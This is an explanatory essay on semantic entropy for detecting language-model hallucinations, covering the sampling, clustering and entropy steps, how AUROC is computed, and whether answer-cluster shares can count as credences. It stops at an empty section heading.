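# What hallucination-detection AUROC scores show about semantic entropy as a credence

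## How semantic entropy is computed and what a credence is

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* as a way to tell when a model's free-text answers can be trusted. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, then used it to pick out wrong answers to trivia questions, life-science questions and school arithmetic problems.

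Researchers judge uncertainty measures such as semantic entropy mostly by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Farquhar and colleagues think the success of semantic entropy at finding errors suggests that language models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier researchers had argued. That is close to saying that the models have credences. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that it will rain has a credence of 0.9 in that proposition. Whether an AUROC can support the claim that models have credences depends on how semantic entropy is computed and what counts as a credence.

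### Strings and meanings

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer, its string probability, is the product of the probabilities along the way:

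$$P(s\mid x)=\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, and $s_{<i}$ is the tokens before it. The product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give a string probability of about 0.000014, even if the model would give an answer with the same meaning nearly every time.

A model can word the same answer in many ways, and it spreads its probability over all of them. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings but the same answer to a question about France's capital. Kuhn and colleagues used an invented example to show how this affects entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy, $H=-\sum p\ln p$, is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. If a model answers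 "Paris" (0.5), "Rome" (0.4) and "London" (0.1), the entropy is 0.94 nats. If the answers are instead "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1), the entropy over strings is still 0.94 nats, although the model now gives the right city nine times in ten. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris strings before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33 nats.

Naive entropy treats each different wording as a different answer. It is one of the token-level baselines, scores that researchers compute from the probabilities of tokens or strings without grouping them by meaning.

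### Sampling, clustering and taking the entropy

The first of the method's three steps is sampling. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the token probabilities before the draw, and temperatures above 1 flatten them. The researchers also excluded unlikely tokens by drawing only from the 50 most probable ones (top-K sampling) and only from the smallest set that holds 90 per cent of the probability (nucleus, or top-p, sampling). Separately, they drew one answer at temperature 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best answer, and this is the answer that an evaluation marks right or wrong.

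The second step sorts the samples into clusters of answers that mean the same thing. Two answers share a cluster if each entails the other. The answers are read as replies to the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing, while "Paris" as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" entails "The capital of France is Paris." A second model judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a comparatively small model that its developers had fine-tuned for this task, and Farquhar and colleagues settled on GPT-3.5 with a short prompt. The algorithm takes the answers one by one, compares each with the first member of every existing cluster, and opens a new cluster if none matches. Comparing with one member is enough only if two answers that match a third also match each other, which holds for answers that truly mean the same thing but not necessarily for those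 a classifier matches. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand and found their classifier right on 92.7 per cent of them for one question set and 95.5 per cent for another.

Some errors occur even though the sampled answers don't conflict. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave "1998" while others gave "1 October 1998". The date entails the year, but the year does not entail the date, so the algorithm put the answers in two clusters and classified the question as uncertain.

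The third step adds up the probability in each cluster and takes the entropy of the result:

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x),\qquad SE(x)=-\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

Summing over every string with a given meaning is infeasible, so in practice the sum covers only the sampled strings. Farquhar and colleagues also replace each string's log-probability with its average per token, so that answers do not look uncertain merely because they are long. With this length normalisation, the fifty-token answer above counts as 0.8 instead of 0.000014. Three such answers in one cluster would add up to 2.4, which cannot be a probability, so the researchers divide each cluster's total by the total over all sampled clusters. They concede that length normalisation has little theoretical justification. The cluster "probability" in their main estimator is a weight built from per-token averages,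 and it need not equal the chance that the model produces that meaning. Published semantic entropy values are also not all on the same scale. The estimator printed in the 2023 paper averages $-\ln P$ over the clusters with equal weights, which gives 1.20 for the 0.9 and 0.1 of the Paris case, where the weighted formula gives 0.33.

Discrete semantic entropy is the entropy of the fractions of samples that fall in each cluster, so it doesn't need token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues devised it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities they could not see at the time, and found that it detected errors about as well as the main version. A cluster's share is the fraction of samples, or of probability, that falls in it. In the discrete version, as the number of samples grows, the share converges to the probability that this model, with this prompt and these sampling settings, gives an answer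 with that cluster's meaning.

Suppose that a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times.

| Meaning cluster | Wordings among the samples | Share $p$ | $-p\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (3), "It's Canberra" (2), "The capital is Canberra" (1), "Canberra is the capital of Australia" (1) | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (2) | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (1) | 0.1 | 0.23 |

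The last column adds up to 0.80 nats, the discrete semantic entropy. Counting each wording separately gives 1.70 nats. The difference of 0.89 (calculated from unrounded figures) comes entirely from the four ways of saying "Canberra", so it reflects variation in wording, not uncertainty about the city.

The entropy of 0.80 describes the question as a whole, and it would be the same if seven samples had said "Sydney" and two "Canberra". With ten samples, entropy can range from 0 to 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten, so it is not on the scale of a probability. A share is a number from 0 to 1 that describes one answer, and this question has three shares, one for each answer. You can calculate the entropy from the shares, but not the shares from the entropy. Ranking questions by entropy can also give a different order than ranking them by the leading answer's share. A 7/1/1/1 split has a higher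 entropy than a 5/5 split (0.94 versus 0.69), which suggests more doubt, but its leading answer also has a larger share (0.7 versus 0.5), which suggests less.

So the share is the natural candidate for a credence in an answer, and the entropy at most summarizes several such candidates. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines a model's "semantic confidence" as the probability of its most likely meaning cluster, and checks how often that answer is right.

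### What philosophers ask of a credence

A credence is a propositional attitude, like a hope, a fear or a belief. Each is an attitude towards a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses and can be true or false. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and its French translation express the same proposition, so a credence in it should not depend on the language of the question.

A set of credences ranks propositions by confidence. Titelbaum, in the textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, uses a distinction from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap to show what numbers add to a ranking. Air can be warm, it can be warmer than other air, and it can have a temperature. Similarly, a person can believe something, be more confident of it than of something else, or have a credence of 0.9 in it. A ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps. In Titelbaum's example, a job applicant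 with one offer is competing with another candidate for a better job, and a friend tells him she is more confident that he will get it than that the other candidate will. If her confidence splits 51 to 49, he should probably not turn down the offer he has. Titelbaum also warns against reading too much into the numbers. Someone may be more confident that a party will lose an election than that it will win without there being any fact about how much more.

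Credences should also tend to be higher for true propositions than for false ones. Calibration is a stricter demand on the numbers themselves. For example, about 80 per cent of the propositions that someone holds with a credence of 0.8 should be true.

Credences should be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, whatever the facts are. Credences in a claim and its negation should sum to 1, and nobody should be more confident of a proposition than of something it entails. Cluster shares can break this second rule. If six of ten samples date the BSkyB launch to 1 October 1998 and four just to 1998, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. Read as credences, they imply more confidence in the exact day than in the year. This happens because clustering by two-way entailment puts answers with different meanings in separate clusters even when both can be true, then makes the shares sum to 1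 as if the answers were mutually exclusive.

Credences must also respond to evidence. Titelbaum imagines a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and then reads about new difficulties with reactor design. She still believes it, but she should be less confident. Bayesian epistemology, which treats rational credences as probabilities, gives an exact rule for such changes. After learning $B$ and nothing else, a person's new credence in $A$ should equal their old credence in $A$ given $B$, which is their old credence in both together divided by their old credence in $B$.

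Credences also guide choice. Whenever the same physicist drives, she stakes her life on her belief that her brakes will work, but she would not stake it on her belief about fusion. Explaining why she acts differently requires a difference in the degree of belief.

### From a share to a credence

Researchers counted a model's answers to find out what it believes before they used semantic entropy to detect errors, and philosophers have examined the method. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe it as one of three techniques that researchers use, along with asking the model for a number and reading off the probability of a token such as "True". In their example, a model is asked who directed *Fight Club*. If it answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials, the researcher infers a credence of about 0.95 in that answer. If 40 trials give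 Fincher, 25 Quentin Tarantino and 35 Sofia Coppola, the inferred credence in Fincher is about 0.4.

Keeling and Street object that the frequencies depend on settings the user picks, while a credence, if the model has one, should lie in the model. Suppose a model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1. These become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at temperature 2. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8 removes the third answer and leaves 0.78 and 0.22. Keeling and Street think the objection can be answered, because temperature 1 is the natural setting, since models are usually trained at it, and sampling without a cut-off keeps the distribution the model learned. The published method for semantic entropy uses temperature 1 but cuts off unlikely tokens. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method is not particularly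 sensitive to the details of sampling, which is reassuring for detecting hallucinations, where only the relative size of the scores matters, but does little to justify reading 0.7 as a degree of belief.

Keeling and Street's remaining objection is that nobody has explained why answer frequencies should reveal a credence at all. A person who is 70 per cent sure that Australia's capital is Canberra says "Canberra" every time she is asked, not seven times in ten. A model that samples its answers behaves differently, and it is an open question whether its answer frequencies relate to its beliefs as her confidence relates to hers. Nakkiran and colleagues offer part of an explanation. A model that learns to predict text is penalized whenever how often it gives an answer differs systematically from how often that answer is right, so training should remove the mismatch where the model can easily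 learn to do so. This would explain why the frequencies match accuracy, but would not by itself show that they play the part of a belief.

Keeling and Street look for a bridge principle, a rule that turns the probabilities of tokens into a credence in a proposition. The probability of "Yes" in reply to "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" is not enough, because "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by adding the probabilities of synonyms together, a step for which Keeling and Street cite Kuhn and colleagues. But the totals for "Yes" and "No" do not sum to 1, since some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens (their examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke"). Dividing each total by the combined total fixes this, but it discards "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which also express reasonable attitudes to the question. Keeling and Street see no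 obvious way to combine a 70 per cent probability of "Yes" and a 12 per cent probability of "probably" into one degree of confidence.

The same problem arises with open questions. If seven samples say "Canberra" and three say "I don't know", Canberra's share is 0.7 of all samples but 1.0 of those that name a city, and the entropy formula does not determine which share to use. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes three quantities. "Unexpressed mass" is the probability outside the listed meanings. A "lexical composition" is what remains after grouping and normalising. A posterior is the probability that a hypothesis should have given the evidence, and it requires a prior and a model of how the evidence arises. By these definitions, a cluster share is a lexical composition, and treating it as a posterior requires further argument.

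Semantic entropy groups different wordings of the answer by meaning, but it starts from a single wording of the question. Keeling and Street point out that models can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", and no principle determines which to prefer. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026), a position paper, argues more generally that in language models "credences attach to phrasings rather than propositions". It says a pure language model would refute this if its credences stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation and added up correctly over the instances that a claim entails. Farquhar and colleagues mention rephrasing the question as a possible extension of their method, which could in principle account for variation in the question's wording as well.

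### Which properties a credence must have

Philosophers disagree about which of these properties make something a credence and which only make it a good one. Titelbaum separates two claims that Bayesians share. The descriptive claim is that people have attitudes that numbers can usefully represent. The normative claim is that rationality requires those numbers to follow rules close to those of probability. On this division, someone whose credences in rain and in no rain sum to 1.2 still has credences, but they are irrational. Titelbaum adds that some philosophers, including Donald Davidson and Jaegwon Kim, do not think the two claims can be separated so cleanly, because meeting certain norms is part of having an attitude at all.

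A separate, older dispute divides behaviourists from mentalists. Behaviourists hold that a credence is a construct that theorists derive from an agent's preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if those preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, exactly one credence function represents the agent as maximising expected utility. On this view, credences are coherent and guide choice by definition, and an agent who breaks the axioms has no such function. Mentalists hold that credences are real psychological states that, together with desires, cause behaviour. For them, a credence must help produce action, and calibration is a virtue it may lack. Others treat credence as primitive rather than defining it through bets or preferences.

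Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a language model mean it in the mentalist's sense, because those researchers cite answer frequencies and reported confidence as evidence rather than consistent choices. They think language models plausibly have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. Other researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, that use a model's internal activations to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street accept that this shows the model contains information about truth, but note that probes could give the same result by detecting desires that happened to correlate with truth.

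The choice of theory therefore changes what a test result means. Suppose we test a model on many claims and their negations, and its shares for each pair seldom sum to anything near 1. On Titelbaum's division, the model may still have credences, though poor ones. If coherence is instead part of what makes a state a credence, such widespread failure is evidence that the model has none.

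## How a hallucination-detection AUROC is produced

Researchers calculate an AUROC for semantic entropy using questions with known answers. For each question, they compute the semantic entropy of the model's sampled answers and mark a separate low-temperature answer right or wrong. The AUROC measures how well the entropies separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

### Questions, samples and labels

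The model has to get a fair number of the questions wrong, or there are few errors to compare with its correct answers. Some question sets come with a passage that contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues withheld these passages because the models otherwise made too few mistakes to study usefully. They also used open questions instead of multiple choice, since people mostly use language models to write free text.

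The researchers grade an answer that is not one of the samples. The entropy therefore describes the spread of answers to a question rather than the particular answer being graded. The graded answer usually has the meaning that most samples share, but not always. Suppose six of ten samples say "Canberra" in six wordings that all start differently, and the other four just say "Sydney". At a temperature of 0.1, the model nearly always picks the most probable token at each step, so the graded answer will probably be "Sydney", even though more samples say "Canberra".

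The correctness label comes from a text-overlap rule, a judge model or a person, and any of them can make mistakes that change the AUROC.

The label also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. A model can also give the same wrong answer in nearly every sample, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. These repeated errors have low entropy but still count as wrong, so they lower the AUROC. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations.

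### Counting pairs

Suppose that $W$ graded answers are wrong and $R$ are right. Let $u_i$ be the uncertainty score of the $i$-th wrong answer and $v_j$ the score of the $j$-th right answer. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{WR}\sum_{i=1}^{W}\sum_{j=1}^{R}h(u_i-v_j),\qquad h(d)=\begin{cases}1 & d>0\\ \tfrac12 & d=0\\ 0 & d<0\end{cases}$$

The formula pairs every wrong answer with every right one. A pair counts 1 if the wrong answer has the higher score, 0.5 if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. The AUROC is the average over all pairs, so it depends only on the order of the scores.

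This example uses five questions with ten samples each. The model's graded answers to three questions are right, and the samples for those questions split into meaning clusters of 10/0, 9/1 and 7/2/1. The graded answers to the other two are wrong, and their samples split 5/5 and 2/2/2/2/1/1. The table shows what each of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer adds to the count, with the discrete semantic entropy in brackets.

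| | Right: 10/0 (0) | Right: 9/1 (0.33) | Right: 7/2/1 (0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: 5/5 (0.69) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong: 2/2/2/2/1/1 (1.75) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In the other pair, the right answer's samples split 7/2/1 and the wrong answer's split 5/5, so the right answer has the higher entropy even though its leading cluster is larger. Ranking the questions by the leading cluster's share of the same samples would put all six pairs in order and give an AUROC of 1.

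AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a term from wartime radar engineering. Each threshold flags every answer that scores at or above it and gives one point on the curve. The point's vertical position is the share of wrong answers flagged, and its horizontal position is the share of right answers flagged. Lowering the threshold step by step traces the curve. In the example, a threshold of 1.75 flags one of the two wrong answers and no right ones. Lowering it to 0.80 adds a right answer, and lowering it to 0.69 adds the other wrong one. The curve is therefore at a height of 1/2 over the first third of the horizontal axis and at 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6. Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020) explain in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* that the area always equals the result of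 counting pairs.

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average. Kuhn and colleagues define AUROC as the chance that a *right* answer has the higher uncertainty score, which is backwards. A good measure would score below 0.5 by that definition, but their results clearly follow the usual definition.

Ties matter because a model that gives the same answer ten times always has an entropy of 0, whether it is right or wrong. If the example had a sixth question that the model got wrong the same way all ten times, that error would tie with one right answer and score below the other two. It would add half a point from three pairs, and the AUROC would fall from 0.83 to 5.5/9, or 0.61. Such ties are common in practice. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) plotted the scores of Qwen3 4B, a small model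 from Alibaba, on trivia questions, and many right and wrong answers had an entropy of zero.

You can't tell from an AUROC how likely a flagged answer is to be wrong, although Farquhar and colleagues write that AUROC captures both precision and recall. The ROC curve does plot recall, the share of wrong answers that a threshold flags. But precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, also depends on how often the model errs. Suppose a threshold flags 80 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 80 per cent of the flagged answers are wrong. If only a tenth of all answers are wrong, 31 per cent of the flagged answers are wrong. The point on the curve is the same in both cases.

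### The 2023 results

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four of Meta's 2022 OPT models, which ranged from 2.7 billion to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models had to answer from memory, and CoQA, a set of conversations about passages that the models could see. They generated the graded answer with beam search, which develops several candidate answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, instead of sampling at a low temperature. They counted the answer as right if its Rouge-L score against the reference answer was above 0.3. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

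The 30-billion-parameter model answered 51 per cent of the TriviaQA questions and 82 per cent of the CoQA questions correctly. On TriviaQA, that makes about 16 million pairs of a wrong and a right answer. These are the AUROCs for that model:

| Uncertainty score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Naive entropy, length-normalised | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of meaning clusters | 0.79 | 0.66 |

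The last row counts the different meanings among ten sampled answers and uses no probabilities. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 3.89 meanings when its graded answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting them ranked the answers nearly as well as the two entropies did. On CoQA, the averages were closer (1.77 and 1.27), and counting did much worse.

The sampling temperature also affected the score. Semantic entropy and length-normalised naive entropy both had their highest AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, where the samples were varied but still sensible. On CoQA, naive entropy scored higher than semantic entropy at high temperatures. Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 clustering decisions by hand at a temperature of 1.5 and found only 61 per cent correct, because many answers had become nonsensical strings of words from the passage.

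Kuhn and colleagues also compared semantic entropy with P(True), in which the model judges its own answer. The model first samples several answers to a question. The researchers then show it the question, those samples and one proposed answer, and ask whether the proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false. In the example prompt, the question is who the third US president was, the samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, and the proposed answer is James Monroe. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true" as its next token. The method works poorly without worked examples, so the researchers put ten in the prompt. P(True) still did so much worse than semantic entropy that they left it out of their opening chart to avoid stretching the scale.

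Kuhn and colleagues chose AUROC over the Brier score, a common way to test probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the lowest average penalty by reporting the true probabilities. They argue that computing the Brier score for free text is intractable because it would require the total probability of every possible way of saying the right answer. But an entropy is an average over the model's own outputs, so a sample of them is enough to estimate it.

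This is a reason of convenience, and not a very strong one. Sampling is also enough to estimate the probability of a meaning, since the share of samples in the right answer's cluster estimates the probability of that answer. With ten samples this estimate is rough, but so is the entropy estimate. Nakkiran and colleagues later tested such shares against accuracy. Kuhn and colleagues used AUROC because of what they thought they could compute, so their choice isn't evidence about whether the shares would have done well on the Brier score.

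### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues used five sets of questions: TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge from Wikipedia), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (word problems in elementary-school mathematics). From each they drew 400 questions for testing and another 400 for the methods that need training. They tested six models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They prompted the models to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", and the answers averaged 96 characters.

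The researchers drew the samples and the graded answer as described earlier. They had GPT-4 judge whether the graded answer meant the same as the reference answer, because text overlap is unreliable for comparing a full sentence with a reference of a word or two.

The researchers compared semantic entropy with naive entropy, P(True) and embedding regression. Embedding regression uses the model's final hidden state, a list of numbers that the model computes from the text before it predicts the next token. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the model would answer a question correctly. This training requires questions that someone has already marked. Semantic entropy needs no marked examples, while P(True) had up to 20 in its prompt.

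| Uncertainty score | Marked examples needed | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Up to 20, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | None | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A training set | 0.687 |

The figures are averages over the 30 combinations of six models and five question sets. On average, a wrong answer had more semantic entropy than a right one in 79 of 100 pairs, compared with 69 of 100 for naive entropy. Embedding regression did worse than both when the researchers trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another.

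P(True) and embedding regression both produce a probability that a particular answer is right, which looks more like a credence than an entropy does. This doesn't affect their AUROCs, which depend only on the order of the scores. Each AUROC also covers one model and one question set, so a biology question is never paired with an arithmetic problem. The same score could therefore mean quite different things in the two subjects without affecting the mean AUROC.

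Farquhar and colleagues did not report standard errors, arguing that the spread of results depends more on the choice of models and question sets than on the method, and that consistent results across question sets are better evidence. The AUROC of semantic entropy was stable, between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and the researchers think it may become more competitive for very capable models.

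The 2024 figures are not directly comparable with those from 2023. Semantic entropy's lead over length-normalised naive entropy grew from 0.03 on TriviaQA and 0.01 on CoQA to an average of 0.10, but the models, most of the questions, the length of the answers and the grading had also changed. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues say that a new way of estimating the entropy gave much better results. They also fixed bugs in how the earlier code handled tokens, which had made the 2023 results "much worse than they would have been otherwise".

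### Accuracy after rejecting questions

Farquhar and colleagues also report AURAC, which measures what a user would gain from the scores if a system refused to answer the questions with the highest uncertainty. The system's rejection accuracy at 80 per cent is its accuracy on the 80 per cent of questions with the lowest uncertainty. AURAC is the area under the curve of rejection accuracy across all cut-offs.

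In the five-question example, the order from least to most uncertain is right, right, wrong, right, wrong. A system that answers only the first question, or the first two, has an accuracy of 1. With three, four and five questions, its accuracy is 0.67, 0.75 and 0.60. The average of these five accuracies, a simple version of AURAC, is 0.80. Ranking both wrong answers last would raise it to 0.87, the maximum for a model that gets 60 per cent of the questions right. So a high AURAC can come from a good uncertainty score or just from an accurate model, while a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 however accurate the model is.

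Phillips and colleagues correct for this by plotting the error rate instead of the accuracy. From the area under that curve, they subtract the area that a perfect ranking would give. In the example, the average error rate is 0.20 and the best possible is 0.13, so the excess is 0.07.

### Claims in biographies

Besides the short-answer tests, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other detailed coverage. GPT-4 split the biographies into 150 factual claims, and the researchers marked 45 of them false by hand. Pairing each false claim with each of the other 105 gives 45 × 105 = 4,725 pairs.

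For each claim in a biography, the researchers had GPT-4 write six questions that the claim could answer, and then answer each question three more times. They didn't just regenerate the sentence, because the new one may be about the person's family where the old one was about their job. For each question, they computed the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, and they averaged the six results. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, so they set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

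They compared the result with two alternatives. One simply asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other, a version of P(True), asked the question ten times and took the share of "yes" answers. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than both, although P(True) was slightly more accurate once the system had rejected more than 20 per cent of the claims. Farquhar and colleagues remark that simply asking should work very well if models have good knowledge of what they know, but in this test it did much worse than semantic entropy. The evidence is limited, though, because the test covered only 21 people and one model.

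This test comes closer to measuring a credence in a proposition, since each score is for a single claim. But entropy ignores which side of a disagreement the claim is on. If all three new answers agree with each other and contradict the claim, the split is 3/1 and the entropy is 0.56. If one new answer supports the claim and the other two agree on something else, the split is 2/2 and the entropy is 0.69. The claim with no support therefore gets the lower uncertainty score, even though a credence based on the same answers would rate it less likely to be true.

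### Newer models

The models in these two papers date from 2023 or earlier, including the version of GPT-4 in the biography test. Phillips and colleagues ran a similar evaluation on four newer but small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They also trained a probe, a classifier much like embedding regression, to predict from the model's internal representation of the question whether its answer would be right. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

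| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |

Semantic entropy still ranks answers much better than chance, but its AUROC varies by 0.13 between models on the same set of questions, and it no longer always beats the trained classifier. The 2024 range of 0.78 to 0.81 was narrower, but it came from results over several question sets, which smooths out differences. Phillips and colleagues caution that larger models may fail in different ways, so none of these figures can replace a test of the leading models of 2026.

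## What the ranking does show about credence

An AUROC of about 0.8 means that a model's answers to a question usually vary more in meaning when its graded answer is wrong than when it is right. Farquhar and colleagues see this as evidence of self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who devised P(True), had already argued that language models mostly know what they know. Farquhar and colleagues think models are even better at this than that work suggested, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". They mean that a model's answers contain information about its reliability that the model may fail to report when asked.

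### The case for self-knowledge

Semantic entropy uses only the model's own answers, and researchers need correctness labels only to calculate the AUROC. If wrong answers tend to get higher scores, then how widely a model spreads its answers must be related to whether it is right. A trained classifier such as embedding regression gives weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because it learns from correctness labels and may pick up a pattern that plays no part in how the model answers.

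Semantic entropy also puts unrelated questions on one scale. The AUROC may compare the entropy of a question about a cancer drug with that of a question about a film director, though nothing in the method guarantees that the two are comparable. People's credences allow such comparisons, since someone can be more confident about who directed a film than about what a drug does. This is what Carnap called the comparative notion. A high AUROC is evidence that something in the model orders questions in this way, and that the order tracks whether its answers are correct.

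Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.84 for semantic entropy on five question sets with Google's Gemma 7B. Semantic entropy beat P(True) and embedding regression on all five, although both use labeled examples in the original method.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) has the sharpest contrast between what a model's answers reveal and what it reports. With five samples per question, discrete semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.85 for Llama 2 7B on four question sets. P(True) had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.47, so the model slightly tended to rate its wrong answers as more likely to be true than its right ones. Farquhar and colleagues got a much higher average for P(True), 0.70, so the prompt may have suited this model badly. With Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from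 2025, P(True) trailed discrete semantic entropy by only 0.02 to 0.04. The remark that models don't know what they know therefore fits the older model much better than the newer one.

How well the ranking works also depends on the questions. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85 for three small models on TriviaQA, but only 0.61 to 0.71 for the same models on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects.

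Some of this success is just arithmetic. If a question has one right answer and ten samples split 2/2/2/2/1/1, at most two of the samples can be right, whatever the model believes. Suppose a model gives the same answer ten times to half of its questions, and those answers are right only half of the time. It gives ten different answers to each of the other questions, one of which is right, and one of the ten is picked at random for grading. The AUROC is then 0.74, even though half of the model's unanimous answers are wrong.

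Real evaluations are less extreme than this example, because the low-temperature answer can be right more often than its share of the samples. But the example shows that the accuracy of unanimous answers is more informative about the model than the accuracy of scattered ones, because scattered answers have to be mostly wrong, while unanimous answers could be right or wrong.

### Hard questions and uncertain models

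Semantic entropy might predict a model's mistakes only by tracking how difficult the questions are. A schoolteacher who had never seen a language model could also predict many of its mistakes by sorting the questions by difficulty.

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested this possibility while studying when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. They computed a simple form of discrete semantic entropy from short final answers extracted from the model's text. On arithmetic problems they had generated themselves, it detected the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. They initially considered this a success, but withdrew the claim after finding that the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, which a program can calculate from the question without running any model, had AUROCs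 of 0.839 and 0.830 in the same two runs.

The result was different on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The small model was the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the researchers measured difficulty by the number of calculation lines in the reference solution. The table gives AUROCs for predicting the errors of this model and of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the same 250 problems.

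| Score | Errors of the 1B model | Errors of the 12B model |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of the 1B model's answers | 0.871 | 0.639 |
| Calculation lines in the solution | 0.649 | 0.633 |

Semantic entropy did much better than the number of steps at predicting the small model's errors, even though the step count comes from the worked solution, which semantic entropy never uses. The gap was about as large on another 150 problems (0.863 against 0.621). The number of steps is a crude measure of difficulty, though, and a better one might narrow the gap.

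The number of steps predicted both models' errors about equally well, as a measure of general difficulty should. The small model's entropy predicted its own errors far better than it predicted the large model's errors, so it must reflect something specific to the small model. Some of this advantage may arise because Pishehvar and colleagues graded the answer from the largest cluster of the same ten samples they used to compute the entropy.

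A score that follows difficulty could still reflect a credence, since people also become less confident when they see that a sum has many digits. But a rule that counts digits has no beliefs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the arithmetic problems. A score that high is therefore weak evidence of credence until someone has checked how well the questions alone predict errors.

### One score for all the answers to a question

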